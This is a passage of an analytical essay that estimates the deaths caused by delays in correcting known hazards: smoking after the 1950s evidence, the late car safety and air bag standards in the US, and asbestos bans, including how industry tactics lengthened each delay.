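The best starting point for the correction lag is the evidence of 1953–54, with perhaps three years added for experts to assess it. Doubts about method were still reasonable in 1950, so that date is a little early. The 1964 report is too late, because it confirmed what four groups had already concluded.

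The end of the lag is even less definite, because smoking declined gradually. The US Surgeon General's report *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (HHS, 2014) notes that smoking among men took about 15 years after 1964 to fall by a quarter. Among women it rose at first. The share of all adults who smoked was 42% in 1965 and did not halve until some time between 2000 and 2008.

### Counting deaths in a country without tobacco control

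*Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (Holford, Meza and colleagues, 2014) gives the most thorough estimate of what correction achieved. It compares the actual United States from 1964 to 2012 with a hypothetical one in which tobacco control never began. It defines tobacco control as every public and private effort to reduce the toll of smoking, including news and advice as well as laws and taxes.

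The team first reconstructed the smoking history of each generation. They used national surveys from 1965 to 2009 to work out what share of the people born in each year, starting with 1864, were smoking, had quit or had never smoked at each age.

Next they estimated death rates for the three groups. Death certificates give only the overall rate, but cohort studies show how much more often smokers and former smokers die than people who never smoked. Together these are enough to find the never-smokers' rate:

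overall death rate = n × (N + R₁S + R₂F)

Here n is the death rate of people who never smoked. N, S and F are the shares of the population who never smoked, smoke now and used to smoke, and R₁ and R₂ are the relative risks of current and former smokers. This extends Levin's reasoning to people who have quit.

Suppose that at some age 40% of people have never smoked, 40% smoke and 20% have quit. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that in middle age smokers die at about three times the rate of similar non-smokers, and that former smokers carry about a quarter of the smokers' excess risk. So R₁ is 3, R₂ is 1.5, and the sum in brackets is 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.9. If 19 people in every 1,000 die in a year, the never-smokers' rate is 10 per 1,000, and smoking accounts for the other nine deaths.

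The next step repeats the calculation with the imagined shares. If only 5% had quit and 55% still smoked, the sum would be 2.125, and smoking would account for 11.25 deaths. In this example, tobacco control has therefore prevented 2.25 of 11.25 deaths, or 20%. The real model does this for each age, sex and generation.

The imagined shares are the weakest part, since nobody can observe them. Several of the same researchers had built an imagined smoking history for an earlier model, in *Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality* (Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues, 2012). They took quitting rates from people born in 1900–04, who had lived most of their lives before anyone told them of the danger. The rate at which young men took up smoking had levelled off with those born after 1904, so the researchers held it constant. Among women it was still rising, so they continued the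 rise through those born in 1955 and held the rate constant after that.

Holford and colleagues estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8.0 million premature deaths, 5.3 million among men and 2.7 million among women. Without it there would have been 25.7 million deaths, so the share avoided is

8.0 / (17.7 + 8.0) = 31%

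The people saved gained a total of 157 million years of life, about 19.6 years each. The country avoided 11% of the smoking deaths it would otherwise have had in the first decade and 48% in 2004–2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*.

The published range for the 8.0 million, from 7.4 to 8.3 million, is narrower than the real uncertainty. Its two ends come from alternative versions of the imagined history that Holford's team devised, and other researchers have imagined rather different ones. Moolgavkar and colleagues estimated that changes in smoking prevented about 345,000 lung cancer deaths among men in 1991–2000, whereas an earlier projection they cite gave 146,000 for the longer period 1991–2003.

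The model overestimates the number of lives saved by tobacco control if many Americans would have quit without any campaign because they watched relatives die. But 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, points out that the relative risks date from 1999 and understate the danger to current smokers, which lowers the estimate.

Holford and colleagues also credit tobacco control with about 30% of the gain in life expectancy at age 40 since 1964, or 2.3 of 7.8 years for men and 1.6 of 5.4 for women. Van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, put its share of the total gain since 1960 at no more than 14%. Their estimate may be lower partly because it uses life expectancy at birth, which also reflects falling deaths among children that have little to do with smoking.

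### Why the Surgeon General's total is larger

HHS gives a total of 20.83 million deaths for 1965–2014, about three million more than Holford and colleagues.

| Cause of death, 1965–2014 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Smokers' cancers | 6,587,000 |
| Smokers' heart, circulatory and metabolic diseases | 7,787,000 |
| Smokers' lung diseases other than cancer | 3,804,000 |
| Heart disease from secondhand smoke | 2,194,000 |
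| Lung cancer from secondhand smoke | 263,000 |
| Conditions of pregnancy and birth | 108,000 |
| House fires | 86,000 |
| Total | 20,830,000 |

The first three rows add up to 18.2 million, close to Holford's 17.7 million for a slightly different period. Most of the remaining deaths are those of nearly 2.5 million non-smokers killed by secondhand smoke. Kenneth Warner, one of Holford's co-authors, similarly suggests in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) that including secondhand smoke and the years 2013 and 2014 would raise the estimate of lives saved from 8 million to about 10 million.

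The estimate of deaths from secondhand smoke is less certain than the estimates for smokers. Most of these deaths are from heart disease. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of dying from it by a fairly small amount, but heart disease is such a common cause of death that a modest error in the relative risk would change the total by hundreds of thousands.

### How many of these deaths did delay cause?

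Some deaths after 1964 were committed losses, which earlier smoking had already made inevitable. The rest happened because people kept smoking or started after the warning. Of these, only the deaths of people who would have quit or never started under faster policy count as the toll of delay, since the others would have smoked regardless.

Moolgavkar and colleagues estimated the first division for lung cancer. They modelled the actual history, the history without tobacco control, and a third in which every American smoker quit for good in 1965 and nobody took up smoking afterwards. The table gives results for people aged 30 to 84 from one of their six models, which they used as their main example.

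| Lung cancer deaths in the United States, 1975–2000 | Number |
|---|---|
| Would have happened even if all smoking had stopped in 1965 | 1.40 million |
| Happened because people smoked after 1964 | 1.72 million |
| Actual total | 3.12 million |
| Avoided because people quit or never started | 0.82 million |

About 45% of the actual deaths, or 1.40 million, would have happened anyway. Earlier smoking had not made all of these unavoidable, because the figure includes lung cancers in people who never smoked. The researchers acknowledge that their death rates for a country without cigarettes look high compared with the rates in studies of never-smokers, so the true number may be lower.

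Nobody seems to have divided all smoking deaths since 1964 into committed and avoidable ones in the same way. The committed share was higher in the first decade, which the lung cancer study leaves out, but it is probably lower for heart disease, where the risk falls faster after quitting. HHS estimates that smokers who stop by 40 avoid about 90% of the loss of life from smoking, and those who stop by about 60 avoid 40%. Most people who were young smokers in 1964 could therefore still have escaped an early death from smoking by quitting. Warner and Mendez have made the division for future losses by modelling American deaths to 2100 as if all smoking had stopped at the end of 2017.

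No comparable estimate has been published for the last part, the deaths that faster policy would have prevented, but Holford's results allow a rough one. The share of deaths avoided rose from 11% to 48% over about 39 years, or just under one percentage point a year. If the same decline in smoking had begun a year earlier, the share avoided would have been almost a point higher throughout. That extra share of the 25.7 million deaths expected without tobacco control is about 240,000 deaths for each year of delay.

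| Tobacco control begins in | New evidence or verdict | Additional deaths avoided by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Five case-control studies | 3.4 million |
| 1954 | First results from cohort studies | 2.4 million |
| 1957 | British Medical Research Council finds cause and effect | 1.7 million |
| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians agrees | 0.5 million |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | 0 |

By this estimate, ten years of delay account for about one in seven of the 17.7 million deaths. The figure for 1950 is probably too high, because it assumes that Americans would have responded to five disputed studies as they later did to an official finding. Some smokers did respond in the 1950s, and Moolgavkar and colleagues date the start of the change in smoking habits to the middle of that decade. All the figures exclude deaths among non-smokers and all deaths after 2012.

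They also assume that the decline, once begun, would have been as slow as it actually was. The 0.82 million lung cancer deaths avoided by 2000 were 32% of those that an immediate end to smoking in 1965 would have prevented. No government could have achieved 100%, but a faster decline that prevented 50% would have saved about 450,000 more people from lung cancer alone.

### How cigarette makers lengthened the lag

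The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts took years to change, even though nobody profited from it. Cigarette makers did profit from smoking, and they set out to make the evidence linking it to cancer look weaker than it was. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, after the public relations man John W. Hill persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it. The committee could fund sceptics, publicise disagreements and tell smokers that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer.

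The companies' records show that they knew otherwise. Alberg and colleagues describe how the industry closely tracked the evidence while funding prominent critics, including R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. In a 1969 memo, one company wrote, "Doubt is our product." Industry-funded critics were still publicly disputing the evidence twenty years after the 1964 report.

Because a correction is normally made only after people agree, doubters can delay it just by keeping the argument going. When a product kills decades later, they can always ask for another study. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how the same method was used again when evidence emerged against secondhand smoke.

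According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British firm shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary marketing codes were ineffective and promoted them to avoid binding rules. As an alternative to quitting, the companies also offered smokers cigarettes whose marketing implied that they were safer, but the new designs did not make smoking safer. HHS concludes that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s raised the risk of adenocarcinoma, now the most common type of lung cancer. Between a study begun in 1959 and studies of 2000–2010, the relative risk of lung cancer rose from 12.2 to 25.0 for men who smoked and from 2.7 to 25.7 for women who smoked, although smokers were smoking fewer cigarettes. Much of the rise among women must reflect later generations starting younger and smoking for longer.

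No one knows how long the industry's campaign delayed tobacco control. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of the industry's role at scientific meetings, blames it for "significant delays" but does not measure them. Some delay would have occurred anyway. In *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, Berridge attributes Britain's slow start in the 1950s only partly to the industry and the money that tobacco brought in. Half of American men smoked, smoking was part of ordinary social life, and the science was unfamiliar. Still, at 240,000 deaths a year, if the campaign held back American tobacco control by even three years, it led to some 700,000 deaths.

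### Did smokers choose the risk?

One objection to all these totals is that many of the smokers were adults making a choice, not victims. The danger was front-page news after 1964, and every packet soon carried a warning. People may reasonably give up some years of life for something they enjoy, as mountaineers do. A death toll leaves out the pleasure people got from smoking, which a stricter policy would have taken away along with the risk.

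Cigarette companies have used a version of this argument in court. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor says their defence is that everyone always knew smoking was harmful, so a person who started in 1962 had only himself to blame. This contradicts what the industry told the same people for decades, which was that nobody knew.

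The Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988, so people who started smoking in the 1960s and 1970s had an official warning about cancer but not about addiction. Most people who still smoke want to quit. Many started before they could legally buy cigarettes, and in 2014 more than 3,200 Americans under 18 tried their first cigarette each day. Jha notes that the risks are very large for people who start early in adult life and keep smoking, and substantially smaller for those who start later. He adds that most American adults surveyed still don't know how great the danger is.

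Addiction does not remove choice entirely. Most Americans who ever smoked have quit, and some who never quit would probably choose to smoke again. The objection is sound for that second group, and the years of life they lost overstate their net loss. Nobody knows how many of them there are. The objection is weakest for someone who started at 16 in 1955 and stronger for an adult who started in 2005 knowing all the warnings. It does not apply to the 2.5 million non-smokers and the babies who died.

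### The toll now

The most widely used estimate of American smoking deaths is still the HHS figure of more than 480,000 a year, which is based on data from 2005–09. More recent data are available for lung cancer. *Maintaining momentum*, a 2026 review, reports that the American death rate from lung cancer has fallen by more than 48% among men and about 33% among women since its peak in the early 1990s, though better treatment explains some of the recent decline. Lung cancer remains the country's leading cause of cancer death.

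The benefits of correction have come late. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Study Finds Nearly Four Million Pre-mature Lung Cancer Deaths in U.S* (2025) estimates that 3.86 million lung cancer deaths were averted between 1970 and 2022. Moolgavkar and colleagues counted only about 0.8 million up to 2000. The two studies used different methods, but together they suggest that most of the averted deaths resulted from changes that took more than 35 years to show their full effect. Newer measures will be just as slow. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 could, if fully enforced, prevent up to 526,000 premature deaths in the United States by 2100.

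Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide, including deaths from secondhand smoke and smokeless tobacco, according to a World Health Organization figure for 2025 cited in the R Street Institute's *Ending the Cigarette Century*. Jha puts the twentieth-century toll at 100 million deaths. Deaths this century had already reached that number by 2020, and he expects another 250 million before 2050. The great majority will be among people who already smoke, so for the next few decades persuading smokers to quit can save far more lives than stopping teenagers from starting.

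## Road deaths before car safety standards

From 1960 to 1969, about 353,000 people died in cars and light trucks on American roads. Crashes kill within hours or days, while cigarettes usually take decades, so the deaths caused by delaying a car safety rule begin during the delay. That makes the toll of delay easier to estimate for cars than for smoking.

Most of these people were riding without a belt, facing a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard. In a crash, doors could burst open and windscreens come away, throwing people out. Yet several remedies existed. American carmakers had offered lap belts as a factory option on some models since 1956, and motor racing had already shown that belts prevent injury. Inventors in Germany and the United States had applied for air bag patents in 1951 and 1952. By the mid-1960s the industry had developed steering columns that collapse under a driver's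 weight, padded dashboards and tougher windscreens, and many 1967 models had them.

Nobody could see how many of the people killed in car crashes would have survived in a better car. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) recall in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that people usually assumed bad driving made accidents unavoidable and safety did not sell. Carmakers seldom advertised it. In 1966 Congress unanimously passed a law that let a new federal agency set safety standards for all new vehicles. The first standards took effect in January 1968, twelve years after the first factory lap belts.

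### Counting people who did not die

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimated how many lives safety equipment had saved by 2012. Kahane did the work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the safety standards. NHTSA researchers had compared deaths in models built just before and just after each device was introduced to estimate the percentage by which it reduced deaths.

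To explain the method, Kahane imagines 1,000 unbelted drivers in cars of 1960 design who die in frontal collisions with other vehicles. He then adds three devices in the order they appeared.

| Device added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point (lap and shoulder) belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
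| Front air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

Each percentage applies only to the deaths that the earlier devices left, so the three together prevent 62% of deaths and not 79%.

The real calculation has to run backwards, because the records list people who died and not people whom a belt saved. A federal database has covered every fatal crash since 1975. Suppose it contains 381 belted drivers who died in this kind of collision in 1999 models, all with air bags and energy-absorbing columns. Dividing by the share of deaths that each device leaves gives the number who would have died without any of them:

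381 / (0.747 × 0.58 × 0.879) ≈ 1,000

Another 619 drivers must have survived. Nobody can identify them, and Kahane admits that counting them is "a leap of faith", much like attributing deaths to smoking.

The order in which he removes the devices changes how much credit each one gets, but not the total. In the example, the air bag saves 129 people because the belt has already saved many of those the air bag could have helped. If the air bag had come first and worked equally well for unbelted drivers, it would have saved 253.

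The model gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 when applied to all fatal crashes and extended to the years before 1975. All but about 2,900 of those saved were in cars and light trucks. Over the same period, 1,712,855 occupants of these vehicles died, so safety equipment prevented about 26% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. That share rose from 0.4% in 1960 to 56% in 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, and nearly half of the total came in the last ten years of the period.

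The total is based on the assumption that without the equipment Americans would have driven just as far and in the same way. On that assumption, more than 61,000 occupants would have died in 2005, and Kahane concedes that voters might well have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing long before then. The figure of 613,501 is therefore a better measure of the equipment's effect on deaths than of how many more people would have died in a realistic world without it.

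Safer vehicles and greater belt use account for only part of the 81% fall in occupant deaths per mile between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that they cut the risk to 44% of its original level and that all other factors cut it to 43%. Multiplied together, these leave 19%. The other factors include motorways, better emergency medicine, less drunk driving, and a population with fewer young drivers. Most of their effect came between 1965 and 1975, when the vehicles themselves had become less than 10% safer. They therefore account for most of the fall in the death rate in the decade after Congress acted.

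### What the late standards cost

Kahane did not estimate the toll of delay. His yearly figures allow a rough calculation, though, and the arithmetic that follows is not his.

Without any safety equipment, about 357,000 vehicle occupants would have died in 1960–1969. Equipment saved about 3,800 of them. In 1979, eleven years after the first standards, it prevented 10.7% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. At that rate, it would have saved 38,300 people in the 1960s, or 34,500 more than it did. At the 1988 rate of 24.7%, it would have saved about 84,000 more than it did.

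These two figures assume that the whole national fleet already had the equipment in 1960. That is a strong assumption, because new rules apply to new cars and old cars stay on the road for many years. To reach the 1979 level by 1960 at the actual pace, the country would have needed standards in about 1949. A fairer comparison shifts the whole history a few years earlier, so that 1960 gets the protection of 1965 or 1970 and later years shift by the same amount.

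| Imagined history | Additional survivors, 1960–1969 | Additional survivors, 1970–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual progress, five years earlier | 9,400 | 13,400 |
| Actual progress, ten years earlier | 24,000 | 37,000 |
| 1979 level of protection throughout | 34,500 | 12,900 |
| 1988 level of protection throughout | 84,000 | 66,000 |

The death count in this table is reliable, since 99% of the 357,000 deaths really happened, but it is less certain when standards could have been introduced. Standards in 1963 look feasible, since they could have required belts at once and pushed carmakers to finish developing the steering column sooner. Standards in 1958 would have required devices that, apart from the lap belt, barely existed. The avoidable toll for the 1960s was therefore probably nearer 10,000 than 84,000, with a similar number in the following decade.

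The last row depends on seat belt use rather than engineering. In 1979 nearly all cars had belts, but a survey of 19 American cities found that only about 7% of adults wore them. By 1988 many states required people to wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, the fastest rise in the record, and most of the increase came from people starting to wear the belts already in their cars.

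In the 1970s, the US government tried to force people to wear seat belts. Cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up. Safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year. Mashaw and Harfst describe how furious motorists flooded Congress with complaints until it banned the device, along with any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The public delayed this correction without much help from anybody, whereas cigarette makers had to work hard to keep smokers unsure of the danger.

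As late as 1982, analysts advising Congress considered a compulsory seat belt law politically unacceptable, but states began passing such laws within about two years. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that an earlier correction was impossible, including the claim that nothing like the 1988 level was possible in the 1970s.

### The air bag delay

Because so few people wore belts, NHTSA wanted "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. The two kinds were automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes, and air bags, which inflate when sensors detect a crash. Officials first proposed inflatable restraints in 1969, but air bags did not become mandatory in all new cars until 1998.

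| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The agency proposes inflatable restraints for new cars from January 1972 |
| 1970 | It adopts a rule for passive restraints, then postpones it |
| 1972 | A federal court overturns the rule because the agency has not specified the test dummy well enough |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman asks carmakers for a trial of about 500,000 cars instead of a rule |
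| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, reinstates the rule, starting with large cars of the 1982 model year |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the rescission unlawful |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole orders passive restraints in all new cars by the 1990 model year, unless enough states pass belt laws |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags in all cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks by the next |

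Carmakers scaled back their air bag plans whenever a federal rule became less likely, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 study for Congress. In 1970 General Motors told federal regulators that it would have air bags in all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its planned output of cars with air bags from one million to 150,000, and it eventually built about 10,000. It blamed weak demand, though its own officials acknowledged that the company had failed to promote air bags.

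By 1979 those cars had covered more than 700 million miles, and five people had died in them, compared with the ten implied by national figures. With so few deaths, the difference could have been chance, which would produce five or fewer about one time in fifteen. But serious and moderate injuries were also half the expected number, 62 instead of 124, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

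The courts made the agency's task harder. It lost six of the ten cases that carmakers and others brought against its rules in its first decade, by Mashaw and Harfst's count. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a device was practicable, although Congress had created the agency to force the industry to adopt devices that were not yet in use. A manufacturer could then decline to build a device and cite the lack of experience with it. According to a safety campaigner's testimony, one industry executive said that fighting the agency on every minor rule kept it from getting to the major ones.

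The price of air bags was also in dispute. General Motors at one point offered to sell them for about $300 in 1981 money, and later said they would cost buyers more than $600. A leaked Ford memorandum put the cost at up to $1,150 for the buyer but only $135 to $140 for the manufacturer. The economist William Nordhaus warned at the time that carmakers had a strong incentive to give high estimates, because these might persuade the government to drop the rule.

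### Forecasts and results

Campaigners for air bags also overestimated how many lives the devices would save. In *Why the Delay in Saving Lives*, a newspaper column from about 1976, Ralph Nader claimed that air bags could save more than 10,000 lives a year. Transportation Secretary William Coleman put the figure at over 12,000, even as he postponed a decision. By 1982, estimates for passive restraints had fallen to between 6,000 and 9,000.

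By Kahane's method, air bags saved 2,930 people in 2012, when more than nine in ten vehicles on the road had them. The agency's official estimate was 2,213, which counts only the additional deaths that would have occurred if air bags alone had been removed.

The forecasts were wrong mainly because they overestimated how well air bags worked. In 1977 the agency believed that an air bag without a belt prevented 40% of deaths. About 27,000 people a year were dying in front seats, so air bags would have saved 10,800 lives a year, close to Nader's number. In 1991 the traffic researcher Leonard Evans compared pairs of occupants in real crashes and found that an air bag alone prevented about 17% of deaths, a belt alone 41%, and the two together 46%. At 17%, air bags would have saved about 4,600 lives a year. Then Americans started to wear belts, which reduced the number of deaths that air bags could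 prevent.

Even so, each year of delay in fitting air bags to new cars eventually leads to about as many additional deaths as air bags would prevent in a year if every car had them, somewhere between 2,900 and 4,600. Ten years of delay would have led to about 30,000 to 46,000 deaths, or 100,000 by Nader's figure.

Introducing air bags earlier would also have killed people. The agency estimated that air bags had saved 28,244 lives by January 2009 and caused at least 320 deaths, or nearly 90 lives saved for each death. Of the 290 people killed in the air bag deaths it investigated from 1989 to 2003, 184 were children in the passenger seat. Most of these children were unbelted or wrongly belted, and many had slid forward as the driver braked. Early air bags raised the risk of dying in a frontal crash by about a third for children under ten in the front seat.

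Engineers were discussing the danger of air bags to children as early as 1972, and an air bag killed an infant in one of the General Motors cars of the 1970s. The 1982 study for Congress mentioned fears for unrestrained children but concluded that the problem was not significant. Manufacturers made air bags less forceful from 1998, parents moved children to the back seat, and these deaths became rare. A rule requiring air bags in the 1970s would have put the more forceful kind in front of children who almost never wore belts. It would have killed some children while saving adults, though this harm would have been much smaller than the harm caused by acting late.

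General Motors, which opposed air bags, was right when it told the government in 1981 that a compulsory belt law would work better, sooner and for far less money than air bags. In 2012 belts saved 15,485 people, more than five times as many as air bags. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the states might not have passed belt laws so quickly without the air bag rule. Dole promised in her order to drop the requirement for passive restraints if enough states passed belt laws, which gave carmakers a good reason to want those laws.

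### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

All of these estimates assume that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that drivers who feel protected take more risks, and that safety rules had therefore shifted deaths from car occupants to pedestrians without reducing the total. Critics disputed both his theory and his data.

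Kahane's total cannot settle the matter. If belts made people drive more recklessly, some would survive crashes they would otherwise have avoided, and his model would count them as lives saved.

The Volkswagen Rabbit offers a more direct test. From 1975, Volkswagen sold the car in the United States with either ordinary or automatic seat belts. Deaths per car were 51% lower with automatic belts. If better protection made drivers careless, the owners of these cars should have had more accidents, but they made insurance claims at almost the same rate as other Rabbit owners and for similar amounts. The comparison is imperfect because the automatic belts came as part of a luxury package, and its buyers may have been more cautious to begin with.

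Arithmetic also rules out the strong form of Peltzman's claim, at least for recent decades. By 2012 safety equipment was saving about 27,500 occupants a year. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians of all ages died in 2024. Even if overconfident drivers had caused every one of those deaths, they would offset only about a quarter of the 2012 gain. A complete offset was possible in the early 1970s, when equipment saved some 2,000 people a year.

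A partial offset is harder to rule out. From 1983 to 2012, Kahane's measure of everything other than vehicle safety improved only from 51% to 43% of its 1960 level, although drunk driving declined and roads and emergency care got better. He attributes this to more older drivers, the spread of suburbs and the state of the economy. Somewhat bolder driving would have had the same effect on the figures. If it cancelled, say, a tenth of the benefit, the estimated toll of delay would be a tenth too high, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when standards could have begun.

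### Road deaths now

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 a year earlier. The rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest on record for a half-year.

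Over a longer period there has been little progress. TRIP, a transport research group, reports in *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) that deaths in 2025 were still 3% higher than in 2015, though Americans also drove 7% more. In 2024, 22,713 people died inside passenger vehicles, slightly more than the 21,696 Kahane gives for 2012, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the agency changed its vehicle classes in 2020. Other rich countries have done better. Mashaw and Harfst cite data showing that road deaths in 19 of them fell by an average of 56% between 2000 and 2013, while American deaths fell by 31%, the smallest drop of the group.

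Equipment already on sale may be able to prevent some of the remaining deaths. Mashaw and Harfst mention estimates that collision-warning and automatic braking systems could save up to 10,000 lives a year. Nader gave the same number for air bags, and this estimate deserves some of the same doubt.

Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21% of road deaths in 2025, and the number killed each year rose 8% from 2020 to 2025, according to TRIP. Car safety standards have done little to protect them. Of the 613,501 people that safety equipment saved up to 2012, fewer than 3,000 were outside the vehicle or on a motorcycle.

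## Asbestos deaths that continue after the bans

A ban on asbestos saves hardly anyone for decades. Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, cement, brake linings and cloth. Its dust scars the lungs and causes cancer, usually long after people breathe it. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, but in *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)*, Sartore, Stoppa and colleagues (2026) expect deaths from pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, to peak only in 2020–24. They count or forecast about 53,000 Italian deaths from the disease between 1980 and 2034, about 45,000 (85%) of them in 1995 or later.

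### From the first warning to the bans

The table draws mainly on Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warns that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports some 50 deaths among women who made asbestos cloth |
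| 1918 | A US government bulletin records that insurers refuse to cover asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A British survey finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of long-serving workers |
| 1931 | Britain introduces dust rules for asbestos factories |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal lung cancer risk in long-serving workers |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link mesothelioma to asbestos |
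| 1964 | Most experts accept that asbestos causes mesothelioma |
| 1982 | Sweden bans asbestos, with a few exceptions |
| 1992–99 | Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain ban it |
| 2005 | A ban covers the whole European Union |

Strong evidence of asbestosis dates from 1930, when a survey of 363 workers found the disease in a quarter of them. The share rose from none of those with under four years' service to two-thirds of those with 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out people who had already quit through illness. The 1931 rules applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought just two prosecutions by 1968. The rules did not protect people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers, who were often at greater risk than the people who made the products.

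The factory's directors tried to suppress Doll's 1955 study, but it was published. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. Of every 50 lung cancers among asbestos workers who smoked, about 40 would not have happened without the asbestos, and about 45 would not have happened without the cigarettes. Most of these deaths are therefore included in both the asbestos and smoking tolls, so adding the two counts them twice.

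The mesothelioma findings meant that cleaner factories could not protect everyone, because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease and some patients had never worked with asbestos. The South African doctors traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 patients, some of whom had only played on waste dumps as children. In London, more than half of 76 patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the others, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

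The correction lag for a ban is best counted from 1964, which makes it 18 years in Sweden and 35 in Britain. The asbestos industry helped lengthen the lag. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018) describes how asbestos companies paid for research at the federal health agency, attacked independent scientists and kept cancer warnings off their products. One large union called asbestos a health "time bomb", but other unions feared for their members' jobs.

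### Why the deaths come so late

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (Peto, Decarli and colleagues, 1999) reports that the risk rises roughly with the cube of the time since first exposure, and keeps rising for decades after exposure ends. If a man worked with asbestos only from age 20 to 25, his first exposure was 20 years ago when he is 40 and 40 years ago when he is 60. Because that time has doubled, his yearly risk at 60 is about eight (2³) times what it was at 40.

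Smokers who quit by 40 avoid most of the harm from smoking, but asbestos workers who leave the trade at 40 avoid only the risk from further exposure and keep the risk from the dust they have already breathed. A ban therefore mainly helps people who have not yet started work.

Mesothelioma deaths in Great Britain rose from 153 in 1968 to 1,848 in 2001, according to *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005). The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, reports in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) that deaths averaged 2,508 a year in 2011–20 and had fallen to 2,146 by 2024, and that more than 70% of the people who now die of mesothelioma are over 75.

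### The latency lacuna

Long latency also makes it hard to argue successfully for a ban. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient with asbestos in his lungs. The man had said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray added that employers now took considerable trouble to protect workers from dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

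People repeated Murray's reassurance for most of the century. At a conference in 1964, researchers who had followed workers at Doll's factory suggested that the special risks there might have disappeared. By the time doctors see the effects of one level of dust, factories have moved to a lower one, and it takes another 20 to 40 years to find out whether that level is safe. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna".

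Baur reports that in German measurements, the level exceeded by the dustiest tenth of samples fell from 100 fibres per cubic centimetre in the early 1950s to 40 in the early 1960s, 10 in the 1970s and 3 in the early 1980s. In any of these periods, a factory manager could truthfully say that the dust was far below the level that had made current patients ill, but this did not mean the new level was safe. Britain's 1969 limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre was meant to hold asbestosis, or lung scarring, to about 1% of workers over a 50-year career, and it took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level.

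Healthy survivors also made asbestos seem safer than it was. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants told Gee, then a union safety adviser, about the retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party. They were overlooking the colleagues who had died, a mistake Deane had described in 1898.

Still, the reassurance was partly right, because less dust does mean less disease. Researchers can also now gauge future risk without waiting 40 years for the disease to appear. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) describes research that measured asbestos fibres in people's lungs. Among people born between 1945 and 1965, each later group had fewer fibres and a correspondingly lower mesothelioma rate up to age 50. Fibre counts kept falling among people born after 1965, who are still too young for the disease to show. This is good evidence that their risk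 will be lower, though not that it will be zero.

### Would a Dutch ban in 1965 have saved 34,000 people?

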